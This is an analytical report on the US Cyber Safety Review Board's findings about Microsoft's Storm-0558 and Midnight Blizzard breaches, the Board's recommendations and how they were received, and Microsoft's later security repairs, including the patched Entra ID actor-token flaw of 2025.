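The Board could ask for information but not compel anyone to provide it. It had no regulatory or enforcement powers either, as CRN's *Microsoft Slammed By U.S. Board Over Cloud Email Breach* (2024) noted. CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB)* describes the Board as an advisory body with a direct path to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the President.

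The 20 organisations that gave evidence included five cloud providers (Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle), security companies such as CrowdStrike and Wiz, several victims, and government agencies from three countries. Microsoft briefed the Board and answered written questions from November 2023. The chair and deputy chair believed the company had answered everything "to the best of its ability". However, when Microsoft cited attorney-client privilege in response to questions about its uncorrected blog post, the Board could keep asking but could not compel an answer.

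At the House hearing in June 2024, Bennie Thompson said he had heard warnings that the committee's scrutiny would discourage companies from cooperating with the Board. He replied that obstruction would push Congress to consider giving the Board more power to investigate, according to Miller's transcript.

Most of what the Board knew about events inside Microsoft came from Microsoft. Outsiders probably didn't know, for example, that the company had stopped rotating consumer keys after an outage. Damaging facts like this are more credible because they came from Microsoft, which had no reason to invent them. The reassuring claims, such as that there was no sign of a malicious insider, deserve more caution.

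The Board does not identify many of its other sources. About 45 of its report's 179 footnotes contain only the word "Anonymized". One sentence names Google's Threat Analysis Group, yet part of it is cited to an anonymised source. *CSRB Report on Microsoft*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, called the report a "well-earned rebuke" but criticised the anonymised citations and proposed that the Board give a reason for each omission, as agencies do when they redact documents released under freedom of information law.

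Some members also had to judge events in which their own agencies had taken part. CISA, the FBI and the National Security Agency had all helped respond to the intrusion, and officials from each sat on the Board. The Board's recommendations to government mostly concern security standards for cloud services and include little about how those agencies performed.

### The seven grounds

The Board gave seven reasons for calling Microsoft's security culture inadequate:

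1. Microsoft made a series of avoidable errors that allowed the intrusion to succeed.
2. It did not discover the loss of its signing key itself and relied on a customer to report unusual activity.
3. Other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked.
4. It failed to notice that an employee's laptop from a newly acquired company was compromised before letting it connect to the corporate network in 2021.
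5. It left inaccurate public statements about the key's theft uncorrected for months.
6. Midnight Blizzard later got into its executives' email, source code and internal systems.
7. Microsoft's products support national security, the economy and public health, so the company has to meet the highest standards.

The Board's argument that the intrusion was preventable consists of claims about what would have happened if Microsoft had acted differently. The Board wrote that the 2016 key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing keys by hand, finished automating the process and set up alerts for ageing keys. This is true, but the group might have stolen a similarly long-lived replacement.

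The Board's claim about the validation error is much stronger. If Microsoft had avoided the error, or found and fixed it, this key could not have opened any organisation's mailbox, no matter how old the key was or how the group stole it.

The Board also argued that Microsoft could probably have stopped or detected the intrusion with an alarm for tokens that weren't made the way Microsoft makes its own. This argument assumes that the forger didn't know exactly how Microsoft makes its tokens, but Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had studied its technology.

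### The eight mechanisms

The Board's sixth recommendation lists eight ways to protect a login system. It says that each would have helped to prevent, limit or detect this intrusion, and that at least one major provider already used each of them. The assessments in the third column below are stricter than the Board's in several places:

| Mechanism | How it works | Effect on Storm-0558 | The Board's caveat |
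|---|---|---|---|
| Stateful tokens | The provider records each token it issues and looks it up when someone presents it | Would have prevented the intrusion, if Outlook on the web had done the lookup | Outside services that rely on the provider's logins cannot use this approach |
| Automated frequent rotation | The provider replaces signing keys on a schedule, for example monthly | Would probably have prevented it if the theft dates from 2021 | The provider also has to monitor the rotation system |
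| Per-customer keys | Each customer's tenant has its own signing key | Would have limited it, if services checked which tenant a key belonged to | Suitable "in some cases" |
| Bound tokens | A token works only for a particular request or session | Would not necessarily have stopped a forger; would have spared investigators a false lead | The benefit is against stolen and replayed tokens |
| Common libraries | All the provider's services check tokens with the same code | Would have protected organisations' mail, if the code included the key scope check | None specific to this mechanism |
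| Secure key storage | The provider keeps keys in isolated systems and releases them as little as possible | Unknown, because nobody knows how the key got out | Traditional hardware security modules may not work at every scale |
| Linkable tokens | Logs connect each token to the sign-in it came from | Could have revealed it, because the forged tokens came from no sign-in | None specific to this mechanism |
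| Proprietary data in tokens | The provider adds its own data to tokens so that it can recognise them | Could have revealed it | An attacker may notice the data and copy it |

Stateful tokens offer strong protection because the service can check each token against a record of those issued. Suppose Microsoft issues an official a token numbered 5118 and records the number, the official's name and the expiry time. A forger with the signing key then makes a token numbered 9040. The signature is valid, but the mail service finds no record of 9040 and refuses it. If the forger copies the number 5118 from a genuine token, the service can compare the other details with the record.

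The lookup has to happen at the first entry point, which for Storm-0558 was Outlook on the web. Microsoft's own service issued the tokens that the group then used in Exchange Online, so those tokens would have been in the database, and a check only at Exchange Online would have let the group in.

Stateful tokens also have a drawback, because every check requires a database query and legitimate users may be locked out if the database fails. This is a practical concern, since Microsoft stopped rotating keys because of an outage. The Board did not estimate what any of the eight mechanisms would cost. Shostack + Friends Blog approved of that, comparing it to the way the US National Transportation Safety Board recommends safety measures and leaves others to weigh the costs. That division of work is reasonable, but the Board showed only that the mechanisms are feasible and did not establish whether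 each would be worth its cost at Microsoft's scale.

Binding tokens to devices would have protected less against this group than the Board's general claim implies. In one common design, a token contains a fingerprint of a key held by the user's device, and the device must prove that it has that key. This stops someone who has only copied the token, but someone who can sign tokens can insert the fingerprint of their own key. The Board is right on the narrower point that investigators lost time looking for stolen tokens, which binding would have let them rule out. Binding might also have stopped the group from replaying the engineer's token in 2021.

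Per-customer keys and common libraries depend on each other. If Microsoft had given every customer its own key but put all the keys on one list, a service that ignored the keys' labels, as Exchange Online did, would have accepted any customer's key for any other customer. A common library could have made every service check the labels. But Microsoft's library lacked that check at the time, so using it more widely would have spread the flaw until someone corrected it.

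### The same mechanisms against Midnight Blizzard

Almost none of the eight would have made a difference to Midnight Blizzard:

| Mechanism | Effect on Midnight Blizzard |
|---|---|
| Stateful tokens | None: Entra ID had issued the tokens, so they would have been on record |
| Automated frequent rotation | None: the group did not use a stolen signing key |
| Per-customer keys | None: the old test application had real rights in the corporate tenant |
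| Bound tokens | Little or none: the group controlled the applications and could have supplied the required proof |
| Common libraries | None: the tokens would have passed a correct check |
| Secure key storage | None: the group did not need to steal a signing key |
| Linkable tokens | Some help to investigators, but each application logged in separately, so the logs would not have connected the whole attack |
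| Proprietary data in tokens | None: genuine tokens would have contained the data |

A provider could therefore follow all eight items on the list and still have its executives' email stolen by an attacker who guessed a password. Multifactor authentication on the test account would probably have stopped the group, as would removing the old application's rights in the corporate tenant, but the list includes neither measure.

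This is understandable, since the Board was reviewing the theft of a signing key, and Microsoft disclosed the Russian breach only two months before the date of the Board's report. But it makes the list less useful to other providers, because the list covers forged and stolen tokens and the keys used to sign them, rather than old accounts and permissions that administrators have forgotten.

### What else the Board asked of cloud providers

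Sixteen of the Board's 25 recommendations address Microsoft or cloud providers in general. Two are for Microsoft alone. In those two, the Board asks Microsoft's chief executive and board of directors to publish a plan for security reforms with specific timelines, and asks the company's leaders to consider giving new features lower priority until security has improved substantially.

Because Microsoft could not trace the theft, the Board also recommends that providers record all access to signing keys and keep those records for as long as a key is in active use and at least two years after it expires. That minimum might not have been enough here. The 2016 key's certificate expired in April 2021, so two years would have ended in April 2023, two months before the State Department raised the alarm. Microsoft would have had to keep the records longer if a key that services still trust, but that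 should no longer sign anything, counts as being in active use. The Board adds that ten years or more may be appropriate for some valuable logs, which would have covered the 2021 break-in.

The Board also wanted providers to:

- supply security logs at no extra charge and keep them for at least six months by default
- report suspected state-backed attacks to the US government even when no law requires it
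- list all their vulnerabilities in the public CVE catalogue, including those that customers do not have to fix

Providers do not always list flaws that they can fix themselves, so customers may never learn about them. Shostack + Friends Blog doubted that the CVE programme had the capacity to list such flaws.

The recommendations on technical standards were harder to act on. The Board asked bodies such as the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, to add requirements on "stateful credentials" and "credential linking". In *Consider recommendations from Cyber Safety Review Board report*, Heenan told one of the foundation's working groups that he did not fully understand what either term might mean, or what more the group could do about state-backed attackers. Other members suggested mentioning the recommendations in the standard and referring readers to existing guidance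 on managing keys. The group's standard already used bound tokens.

More detailed guidance on tokens took longer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a first public draft, *Protecting Tokens and Assertions* (Regenscheid and Galluzzo, 2025), in December 2025, 20 months after the Board's report.

### What Google, Amazon and Oracle told the Board

The Board's third ground depends on a comparison with Microsoft's competitors. The Board describes three of them:

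| Provider | Its design, as it described it to the Board |
|---|---|
| Google | Stateful tokens as far as possible; automatic key rotation where possible; shorter lives for its remaining stateless tokens; hardware security keys for staff access to the login systems |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Separate keys for each user or role; a signature on each request that can authorise only that action |
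| Oracle | A separate key pair for each customer's tenant, which signs every request |

According to AWS's public documentation, a customer's program never sends its secret key. The program derives a temporary key from the secret key, the date, the region and the name of the service, and signs the request with the temporary key. A thief who copies the temporary key cannot use it for another service or on another day, and one who copies only a signed request can at most repeat that request.

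With designs like these, a stolen customer key should expose only that customer's data. If the companies described their designs accurately, this is an advantage over the system that Storm-0558 exploited. But for each design, the Board cites only its meeting with the company. All three companies compete with Microsoft for cloud customers, and the Board reports no independent test of what they said.

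Investigators had spent months examining how Microsoft's systems had failed, whereas its competitors described how theirs were supposed to work. In 2022, Microsoft could have given a reassuring briefing too, saying that consumer keys gave access only to consumer mail and that it kept its signing keys in an isolated environment, and its staff would have believed both statements.

The Board also compared Microsoft with the combined best practices of several companies. It says that each of the eight mechanisms was used by at least one major provider, but it doesn't say that any provider used all of them. The AWS and Oracle examples also match email imperfectly, because they describe programs that sign each request to a cloud service, whereas people reading webmail usually rely on a browser session that stays open. Google is the closest comparison because it runs a large mail service, but it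 used stateful tokens only "as much as possible".

Google had a particular reason to rebuild its login system because it was a victim of Operation Aurora in 2009. The Board argues that the other providers learned from that campaign while Microsoft did not do enough. It cites Google and an anonymised source for this claim. The claim may well be right, but the Board offers little evidence that outsiders can check.

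A later incident at Oracle shows how a sound design can leave older systems exposed. In March 2025 a hacker offered to sell what they said were six million login records from Oracle's cloud. Oracle denied that anyone had breached Oracle Cloud. It later told customers that the intruder had taken usernames from two obsolete servers outside Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, its current platform. In April 2025 CISA said the scope of the incident was unconfirmed, but advised organisations to reset affected passwords and check their code for embedded login details.

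If Oracle's account is correct, the breach does not disprove what the company told the Board, because the request-signing design belonged to the current platform. But customers who had used the older servers still had to consider whether their login details were safe. Oracle's denial was also narrow enough to be easily misread. The Board had criticised Microsoft for neglecting old systems and for leaving customers with the wrong impression of an incident, and Oracle's case raises both concerns.

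### From errors to culture

The Board wrote that any one of Microsoft's failings "might be understandable", but that together they pointed to a failure of governance and culture. The strength of this argument depends on how independent the failings are. Suppose a company with a good security culture has a 20% chance of any given failing, and a company with a bad culture has a 50% chance. One failing then multiplies the odds of a bad culture by 2.5, and four independent failings multiply them by 2.5^4, or about 39. But four failings with a single cause, such as one neglected system, raise the odds little more than one failing does.

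The failings were spread across Microsoft, which supports the Board's inference. Several on the Board's list share a cause, since the halted rotation, the unfinished automation and the missing age alert all belong to the consumer login system. But mail developers left out the check on key scope, the acquisition process did not detect the compromised laptop, and other staff decided not to correct the blog post. Midnight Blizzard later exploited a test tenant that had nothing to do with consumer keys.

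Still, the Board did not examine Microsoft's competitors as closely as it examined Microsoft, so its comparison does not show that Microsoft was worse. Investigators who spend months inside any large technology company after a breach will probably find unfinished projects and forgotten machines.

Microsoft had good reason to worry about stolen signing keys when it stopped rotating its consumer signing keys in 2021, even allowing for hindsight, which makes a postponed upgrade look reckless once an intruder has exploited it. News of the SolarWinds attack had broken in December 2020. In that campaign, Russian hackers entered many organisations through tampered updates to network management software, and at some of them they stole signing keys and forged tokens to reach cloud email.

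The Board's criticism of the uncorrected blog post depends least on hindsight, because Microsoft knew at the time that the post was wrong. Three weeks after Microsoft withdrew the claim, CRN still reported as fact, in its coverage of the Board's findings, that a flaw had saved the key to a file after a system crash.

The Board's remaining grounds give its conclusion less support. Nobody has shown that the laptop from the acquired company led to the stolen key. The Board did not investigate Midnight Blizzard and relied on what Microsoft had published about it. Microsoft's importance to its customers is a reason to demand more of the company, but not evidence of how its managers made decisions.

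The Board also published little about the management decisions behind its finding on Microsoft's culture. Its report contains no security budgets, staffing figures or internal messages in which managers weigh security against other priorities. Microsoft's decision to halt key rotation is the report's clearest example of such a choice.

Others have since stated the link between culture and the breach more strongly than the Board did. Mark Green, the House committee's chairman, said the Board had concluded that a strong security culture would have prevented the intrusion. Rob Joyce, whose reading has some authority because he represented the National Security Agency on the Board, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (Joyce, 2024) that the Board had pointed to decisions that gave enterprise security too little priority as "a root cause". But the report shows that specific controls would have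 stopped the group, and the Board inferred a poor security culture from their absence and from Microsoft's other failings. The report does not trace the missing key check, for example, to a manager who chose speed over security.

### A warning inside Microsoft

ProPublica published evidence of that kind on 13 June 2024, the morning of the House hearing. It reported that Andrew Harris, a Microsoft security specialist, had spent several years warning colleagues about a weakness in Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS). Organisations run AD FS on their own servers so that employees can sign in once to use both local and cloud services.

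An intruder who takes over an AD FS server can copy its signing key and forge tokens for any employee. These tokens give access to the organisation's cloud services and bypass multifactor authentication. Harris proposed that Microsoft tell customers to turn off single sign-on until Microsoft had a permanent solution. Microsoft's security response centre declined to act because an attacker would first have to get into the customer's server.

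Harris said that a product manager agreed the problem was serious but objected that a public warning would alert attackers. By Harris's account, the manager also argued that the temporary fix could harm Microsoft's chances of winning a huge Pentagon cloud contract and would remove an advantage over Okta, a rival login company. Harris recalled the manager calling the matter "a business decision, not a technical one".

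The security firm CyberArk publicly described the same weakness in 2017, and Russian hackers later used it in the SolarWinds campaign. Microsoft then advised customers to turn the feature off, about three years after Harris had suggested doing so.

Former employees described incentives that fit his account. Nate Warfield, who worked in the response centre, said that people in the Azure cloud division won promotions by releasing new features, not by fixing security bugs. Other former staff said the centre was understaffed and received hundreds or thousands of reports a month.

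Harris's account has weaknesses. He now works for CrowdStrike, a Microsoft competitor. Neither of the managers he named returned ProPublica's calls. Three former colleagues confirmed that he had complained at the time, but they spoke anonymously, and their confirmation does not establish what the manager said to him. Microsoft said that its assessment matched "the industry consensus", and CyberArk's experience partly supports this, since other researchers also dismissed the problem when the firm described it to them.

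However, Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings. Harris's former supervisor confirmed referring him to the response centre, and a New York Police Department official confirmed that Harris had warned him too.

Harris's story is evidence of the choice that the Board inferred, although the AD FS weakness played no part in the Storm-0558 breach, where the key was Microsoft's own rather than a customer's. He warned Microsoft that intruders could steal a signing key and forge tokens, and, if he is right, managers put sales ahead of an immediate fix. His warnings came before the attack, so the objection about hindsight applies less to them.

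The Board never reviewed the SolarWinds attack. If it had, it might have found this evidence itself. Schneier on Security's *On the CSRB’s Non-Investigation of the SolarWinds Attack* (2024) discussed this omission a few weeks after the hearing. But a review would have had to rely on Microsoft's cooperation, whereas ProPublica's main sources on the company's culture were former employees.

### Microsoft's reply

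In its first statement after the Board's report, Microsoft agreed on the need for "a new culture of engineering security in our own networks". This was narrower than the Board's finding, which also concerned the products Microsoft sells. The company's president went further in June, in *Microsoft’s work to strengthen cybersecurity protection* (Smith, 2024). He accepted responsibility for every issue in the report, apologised to those affected, and accepted that stronger steps would have prevented both the Chinese and the Russian breach.

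Microsoft's concession is important evidence that the breach was preventable, because the company knew more about its systems than anyone else. It is weaker evidence about Microsoft's culture, because the company sells so much software to the government that it had good reason to appear humble before Congress, whatever its managers thought of the finding.

Smith also wrote that Microsoft detected 345 million attacks on its customers every day, and that Russia's SVR now fought to keep its access after discovery instead of withdrawing. This helps explain why a company might fail to stop every intrusion, but not why Microsoft stopped replacing consumer keys.

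Microsoft's president objected mainly to the Board's membership. The Record's *Microsoft president tells lawmakers 'red lines' needed for nation-state attacks* (2024) reported that he called it "probably a mistake" to include people who worked for competitors of the company under review. A committee member answered that those people had recused themselves.

The list of participants supports that answer. The four members from outside government worked for a bank, Verizon, the non-profit Center for Internet Security and a policy organisation, and none worked for a rival cloud provider. The list gives only current affiliations, so it does not mention that Dmitri Alperovitch, the deputy chair, had co-founded CrowdStrike, which he left in 2020.

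Several competitors gave evidence to the review despite the recusals. They probably had little influence on the account of the intrusion, most of which came from Microsoft and the victims. They had more influence on the comparison between providers, where the Board relied on their descriptions of themselves.

When committee members asked about the ProPublica article, Smith said he had not read it. He complained that it had been published on the morning of the hearing to dominate the discussion. He therefore did not address the most specific evidence about how Microsoft had weighed security against sales.

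Smith pointed to the Secure Future Initiative, a security programme that Microsoft announced in November 2023, as proof that the company had begun to change before the Board reported. Uren (2024) had written in *CSRB Lashes Microsoft’s ‘Cascade of Security Failures’ + Supply Chain Compromises* that Microsoft returned to business as usual once it had shut Storm-0558 out. That is too harsh if Smith is right that the programme grew out of the company's review of its failings in summer 2023. But the Board knew about the programme and still thought Microsoft's chief executive and directors needed to oversee it closely.

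Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees that when security conflicted with another priority, they should "do security". Bill Gates had given staff much the same instruction in 2002, and the Board quoted his memo as the standard the company had drifted from.

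## What Microsoft repaired, and how the repairs have fared

Microsoft says it has repaired most of the weaknesses that Storm-0558 and Midnight Blizzard used. It reports moving its signing keys into protected hardware, removing millions of unused tenants and putting stronger logins on almost all employee accounts. Outsiders can verify very little of this. In July 2025, well into the work, a researcher found that a Microsoft service had again failed to check where a token came from, a flaw that could have given an attacker access to almost any organisation's tenant.

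### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft launched the Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, and Midnight Blizzard began guessing passwords later that month. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Will Hold Executives Accountable for Cybersecurity* noted that the intrusion went undetected while the programme was under way. That is a weak argument against the programme, which was about two months old when Microsoft detected the group.

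In May 2024, a month after the Cyber Safety Review Board's report, Microsoft widened the programme. Microsoft's *Security above all else* (2024) set goals in six areas: login systems and secrets, tenants, networks, the systems engineers use to build software, threat detection, and vulnerability repair. Microsoft said the goals covered all 16 of the Board's recommendations to Microsoft and cloud providers.

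Many of the goals were absolute. Microsoft promised to protect 100% of user accounts with phishing-resistant multifactor authentication, a login method, such as a passkey, that a fake website cannot capture. It also promised to remove all unused and outdated systems from its tenants and to keep 100% of its security logs for at least two years. Absolute goals make sense because Midnight Blizzard needed only one forgotten account. But Microsoft gave no deadline for any of them in the announcement, although the Board had asked for a plan with specific timelines.

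Microsoft's *Securing our future* (April 2025) put the repair effort at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months, and called it the largest cybersecurity engineering project in history. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejected an earlier version of that claim, noting that Microsoft had halted development of its core software for its 2002 security campaign and had not done so this time. Thurrott did think the company seemed sincere about improving.

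Microsoft divides the work into objectives and reports how many are at each stage. The figures below come from its April 2025 report, Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) and Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026):

| Stage | April 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | None reported | None reported | 3 |
| Nearing completion | 5 | 5 | 3 |
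| Significant progress | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Less progress | 12 | 11 | 10, if the total is still 28 |

The number of objectives that Microsoft had finished or nearly finished rose only from five to six in fifteen months. Microsoft also widened the scope of some objectives during that time, which would hold the count down even if the work went well.

### Executives' pay

Microsoft announced in May 2024 that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress in security. According to ITPro's *Microsoft was slammed for its lax cyber security practices*, Brad Smith said one-third of executive bonuses would be paid only after an independent third-party review.

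Before the new scheme began, Nadella, the chief executive, asked for a smaller cash bonus for the 2024 financial year to reflect his personal accountability, according to a letter from the board's pay committee that GeekWire reported. He received a reduced bonus of $5.2 million. Pringle (2024) reported in Fortune that his total pay still rose by more than 60%, because most of it comes in shares.

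Microsoft first used security as a measure of executives' performance in the financial year that ended on 30 June 2025. GeekWire reported that Nadella, the chief executive, received a bonus of $9.56 million that year and total pay of almost $96.5 million. According to Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2025* (2025), 70% of the chief executive's bonus depends on growth and profit targets and 30% on the directors' assessment of operational performance in three categories, so security determines less than a third of it.

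By a rough calculation, security may have accounted for about $1.1 million of Nadella's bonus, a little over 1% of his total pay. He scored 117% of target on the financial part of the bonus, which had a 70% weight, and 151.67% on the operational part, which had a 30% weight. The weighted result is about 127% of target, so his target bonus was about $7.5 million. If security was one of the three operational categories and all three counted equally, it determined 10% of that target, or $750,000. His average operational score would have raised that to about $1.1 million.

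That financial year closed two weeks before the July 2025 events described below, so those events belonged to the next one. Nadella's pay for that next year fell to $90.6 million. Multiplayer.it's *Il calo di Xbox frena il compenso di Satya Nadella* attributed the missed part of his bonus to falling Xbox revenue and did not mention security. Microsoft does link pay to security, but there is little sign so far that a security failure costs its chief executive much money.

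### The repairs, link by link

Microsoft's progress reports cover nearly every weakness that the two groups used. Besides the reports above, the figures come from Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025), the November edition, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), published in July, and a page on which Microsoft tracks each objective. The table gives the latest figure for each repair:

| What went wrong | Repair | Latest figure | Counted out of |
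|---|---|---|---|
| A private signing key left Microsoft's control | Hardware security modules and confidential computing | About 95% moved to confidential computing (November 2025) | Virtual machines that sign Entra ID tokens |
| A key from 2016 still worked in 2023 | Automatic rotation | In place since September 2024 | No percentage given |
| Exchange Online did not check the key's scope | One common library for checking tokens | More than 94% (November 2025) | Entra ID tokens checked within Microsoft |
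| An old test tenant was still running | Removal of unused tenants | 6.3 million (April 2025), then 560,000 more (November 2025) | No total given |
| An old test application was still running | Removal of unused applications | 1.4 million (July 2026) | No total given |
| That application had powerful rights | Reduction of high privileges | 78% complete (November 2025) | The applications in Microsoft's reduction programme |
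| Credentials in one tenant gave access to another | Isolation of credentials | 98.7% (July 2026) | Not defined |
| A test account had no multifactor authentication | Phishing-resistant login | 99.97% (July 2026) | Pairs of a user and a device |
| Logs from 2021 no longer existed | Two-year retention | 6 of 7 (November 2025) | Major categories of security log |

Microsoft announced in September 2024 that it had moved the signing keys for its consumer and organisational login systems into hardware security modules and a protected area of Windows memory. It later moved the consumer signing service to confidential computing, which processes data in hardware-protected memory designed to keep the machine's operator from reading it. If a signing program crashes there, someone who copies the machine's memory from outside should get only encrypted data.

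These measures would have blocked the crash-dump route if Storm-0558 had used it. Nobody knows whether it did, and Microsoft claims only that the measures help against the methods it suspects. Automatic key rotation is the safer repair because it works no matter how the thief got the key. The Board had suggested monthly rotation, but the April 2025 report does not give Microsoft's interval.

Microsoft's common library for checking tokens repairs the mistake that let a consumer key open government mailboxes. The library checked 90% of Entra ID tokens in April 2025 and more than 94% in November. But Microsoft's original goal was for 100% of *applications* to use standard libraries, and the share of tokens can be much higher than the share of applications. If a company had 100 services and the ten busiest handled 94% of its tokens, it could report 94% after moving only those ten to the library.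 The other 90 would still run their own checks, and an intruder could target any of them.

Microsoft had also promised to check every token against a record of those issued, which is called stateful validation. In November 2025, it reported only "high coverage for critical tokens", without a number. By then it had divided many types of signing key more finely, but the sensitive types only to a limited extent.

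**Old tenants and applications.** Removing these is probably the most useful repair against a repeat of Midnight Blizzard's attack, since a deleted tenant has no accounts whose passwords can be guessed. Microsoft has also built a separate group of tenants with strict access controls for testing and demonstrations. But the number of removals doesn't show how many neglected tenants remain. The 78% figure is more informative about risk, because it means that more than a fifth of the programme to remove excessive rights, like those of the old test application, was still unfinished in November 2025.

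**Logins.** Microsoft's three figures for phishing-resistant login (92%, 99.6% and 99.97%) can't be read as a trend because they measure different things. The first counts employees' everyday work accounts, the second employees and devices, and the third pairs of a user and a device. The account whose password Midnight Blizzard guessed was in a test tenant and may not fit any of these groups. An older statement is more relevant to that account. In May 2024, Microsoft said it was automatically enforcing multifactor authentication in more than one million of its own tenants, including those for testing. Microsoft has removed over six million tenants in all, so that million may have been only a minority of what it had at the time.

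Keeping logs for two years would have helped investigators only a little in 2023. Microsoft suspects the key was stolen during an intrusion that ran from April to August 2021, and logs going back two years from late June 2023 would have covered only the last two months of it. In November 2025, only 72% of Microsoft's services fully complied with its standard log format, which makes it harder to search across services even where the logs exist.

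Microsoft also reports that it finds and removes about 99.5% of live passwords and keys in its code. This figure does not cover emails, where Midnight Blizzard found such secrets.

### Who has checked the figures

Microsoft produced every figure in the table, and no outside audit of them appears to be public. Smith's independent reviewer may have examined some of them, but the results have not been published. The Board would have been a natural choice to follow up on its own recommendations, but the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

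Outsiders could test one of Microsoft's claims, that it rotates its keys, without the company's help. They could regularly save its list of public keys and see how long each key stays on it, much as Wiz did in 2023. This would not reveal where Microsoft keeps the matching private keys.

Customers can also see some of the changes, such as the free audit logs and the more open reporting of flaws. The Board had recommended that Microsoft use the public CVE catalogue to report cloud flaws that customers did not have to fix, and by November 2025 Microsoft had published 53 such entries that year.

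How widely the token library is used is harder to test, because outsiders can't count the services that use it. But they can look for a service that checks tokens badly, and someone found one in 2025.

### The Entra ID flaw of July 2025

Dirk-jan Mollema, a Dutch security researcher, reported the flaw to Microsoft on 14 July 2025 and published the details in September. Microsoft catalogued it as CVE-2025-55241. It involved actor tokens, an undocumented kind of token that Microsoft's own services use to act on behalf of users. An attack would have gone like this:

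1. The attacker sets up a tenant, B, and uses it to request an actor token. Microsoft signs the token, which belongs to tenant B.
2. The attacker wraps it in a second token that names an administrator in the victim's tenant, A. This outer token needs no signature.
3. The attacker sends both to Azure AD Graph, an old interface to Entra ID's directory of users and permissions.
4. The interface accepts Microsoft's signature on the inner token, but does not compare tenant B with tenant A. It treats the attacker as A's administrator.

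The attacker also needed A's tenant number, which is public, and an internal number for the administrator, which Mollema showed how to guess or collect. He concluded that he could have taken over every Entra ID tenant in the world, except probably those in separate national clouds. Multifactor authentication would not have prevented this. Requesting the token and reading the directory left no record in the victim's tenant, but changing the directory did.

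Mollema's flaw resembles the Storm-0558 breach more closely than any of the other later events. In both cases, a service accepted a valid signature without checking whether the token was authorized for the tenant it was being used to access, and the victim had no sign-in to notice. Mollema's flaw was worse in one respect, because it needed no stolen key, so anyone who could create a tenant could have tried it. Moving signing keys into hardware modules did not protect against it, because Microsoft itself had signed the inner token.

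The flaw also shows that the 90% figure for the common library, published three months earlier, was a poor measure of the remaining risk. Azure AD Graph was an outdated interface that Microsoft was already retiring. It is not publicly known whether it used the common library. Either it did, and the library lacked a necessary check, or it was one of the exceptions that can't be identified from a percentage of tokens.

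Microsoft's response was much better than in 2023. It fixed the flaw within three days of Mollema's report, later restricted who could request such tokens, and listed the flaw publicly although customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said it had found no sign that anyone had abused the flaw. Customers could not have confirmed this themselves, because their logs would not have recorded an intruder who only read the directory.

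### Stolen keys on SharePoint servers

In the same month, intruders attacked SharePoint servers that organisations run on their own premises. Microsoft had released fixes for two SharePoint flaws on 8 July 2025, but the fixes were incomplete and attackers found ways around them. Eye Security, a Dutch company that spotted the attacks on 18 July, eventually counted more than 400 compromised systems. Microsoft issued emergency updates within days. It blamed three groups based in China, one of which also spread ransomware.

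The intruders took each server's machine keys. A SharePoint server uses these to sign data that it sends to a user's browser, so that it can verify the data when the browser returns it. With the keys, an intruder can sign harmful data, and the server will accept it and run the intruder's commands. Installing the update fixed the original flaw but did not invalidate the stolen keys, so customers had to replace those too.

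The attacks resembled the Storm-0558 breach in that respect but differed in others. A machine key works only on the servers that share it, so the intruders had to break into organisations one at a time, and SharePoint Online, the version in Microsoft's cloud, was not affected. The underlying failure was faulty software followed by a faulty repair. Few of the programme's main figures measure this kind of failure, because they describe Microsoft's own tenants, keys and staff, and these servers belonged to customers.

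The attacks are therefore poor evidence that Microsoft's cloud repairs failed. They are better evidence about the quality of its products, which the Board also addressed when it criticized the company's culture.

### Engineers in China

ProPublica reported on 15 July 2025 that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. The rules barred foreigners from handling sensitive data, so the engineers told American "digital escorts" with security clearances what to do, and the escorts entered the commands. According to ProPublica, many escorts lacked the technical skill to tell whether a command was harmful.

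Microsoft said it had followed the government's requirements and the escorts were one of several safeguards. Within days it announced that teams in China would no longer support the department's cloud. ProPublica did not report that anyone had used the arrangement to break in.

Unlike the two breaches, this failure involved no stolen credential or bypassed technical check. Microsoft had designed the arrangement and believed that it complied with the rules. However, the decision to use escorts resembles the management decisions that the Board criticised. Escorts allowed Microsoft to use its global workforce on government systems, and it accepted a safeguard that seemed adequate in theory but depended on people who could not judge what they were typing.

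The arrangement also fell outside what the Secure Future Initiative measures. Such a support session could meet all the programme's published goals for accounts and devices, with a phishing-resistant login by the escort, a secure laptop and a complete log. None of these would show that the person choosing the commands was in another country.

### SharePoint and AD FS again in 2026

In July 2026, intruders were again exploiting Microsoft software that customers run themselves. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, reported that CISA had added three newly fixed Microsoft flaws to its catalogue of vulnerabilities known to be under attack. CISA set a three-day deadline for repairing the SharePoint flaws and a two-week deadline for one in Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS), the login software that Andrew Harris had warned his colleagues about before the SolarWinds attack.

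The AD FS flaw lets an intruder gain greater privileges and is not the weakness that Harris described. But together the two cases suggest that Microsoft has reduced its own risk more than its customers' risk. Microsoft had reported by November 2025 that it no longer used AD FS in its own productivity environment. Moving away from an old product is reasonable, but it doesn't reduce the risk for customers who still run AD FS and have to keep repairing it.

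### Is the programme working?

Microsoft defends its repairs by pointing to the amount of work it has done and the specific routes it has closed. In July 2026 it argued that attackers face "a shrinking set of viable paths". Dark Reading reported that Tom Corn, the chief product officer of the security company Ontinue, called the programme's scope impressive when Microsoft widened it in 2024, but he was judging the plan before he had any results to go on.

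A good argument supports Microsoft's claim. Midnight Blizzard needed a neglected tenant, an account without multifactor authentication, an old application and excessive rights for that application, and Microsoft has worked on all four. If each repair independently removed even 80% of the opportunities, only 0.2^4, or 0.16%, of such combinations would remain. The real reduction is probably smaller, because a neglected tenant is likely to have missed all four repairs.

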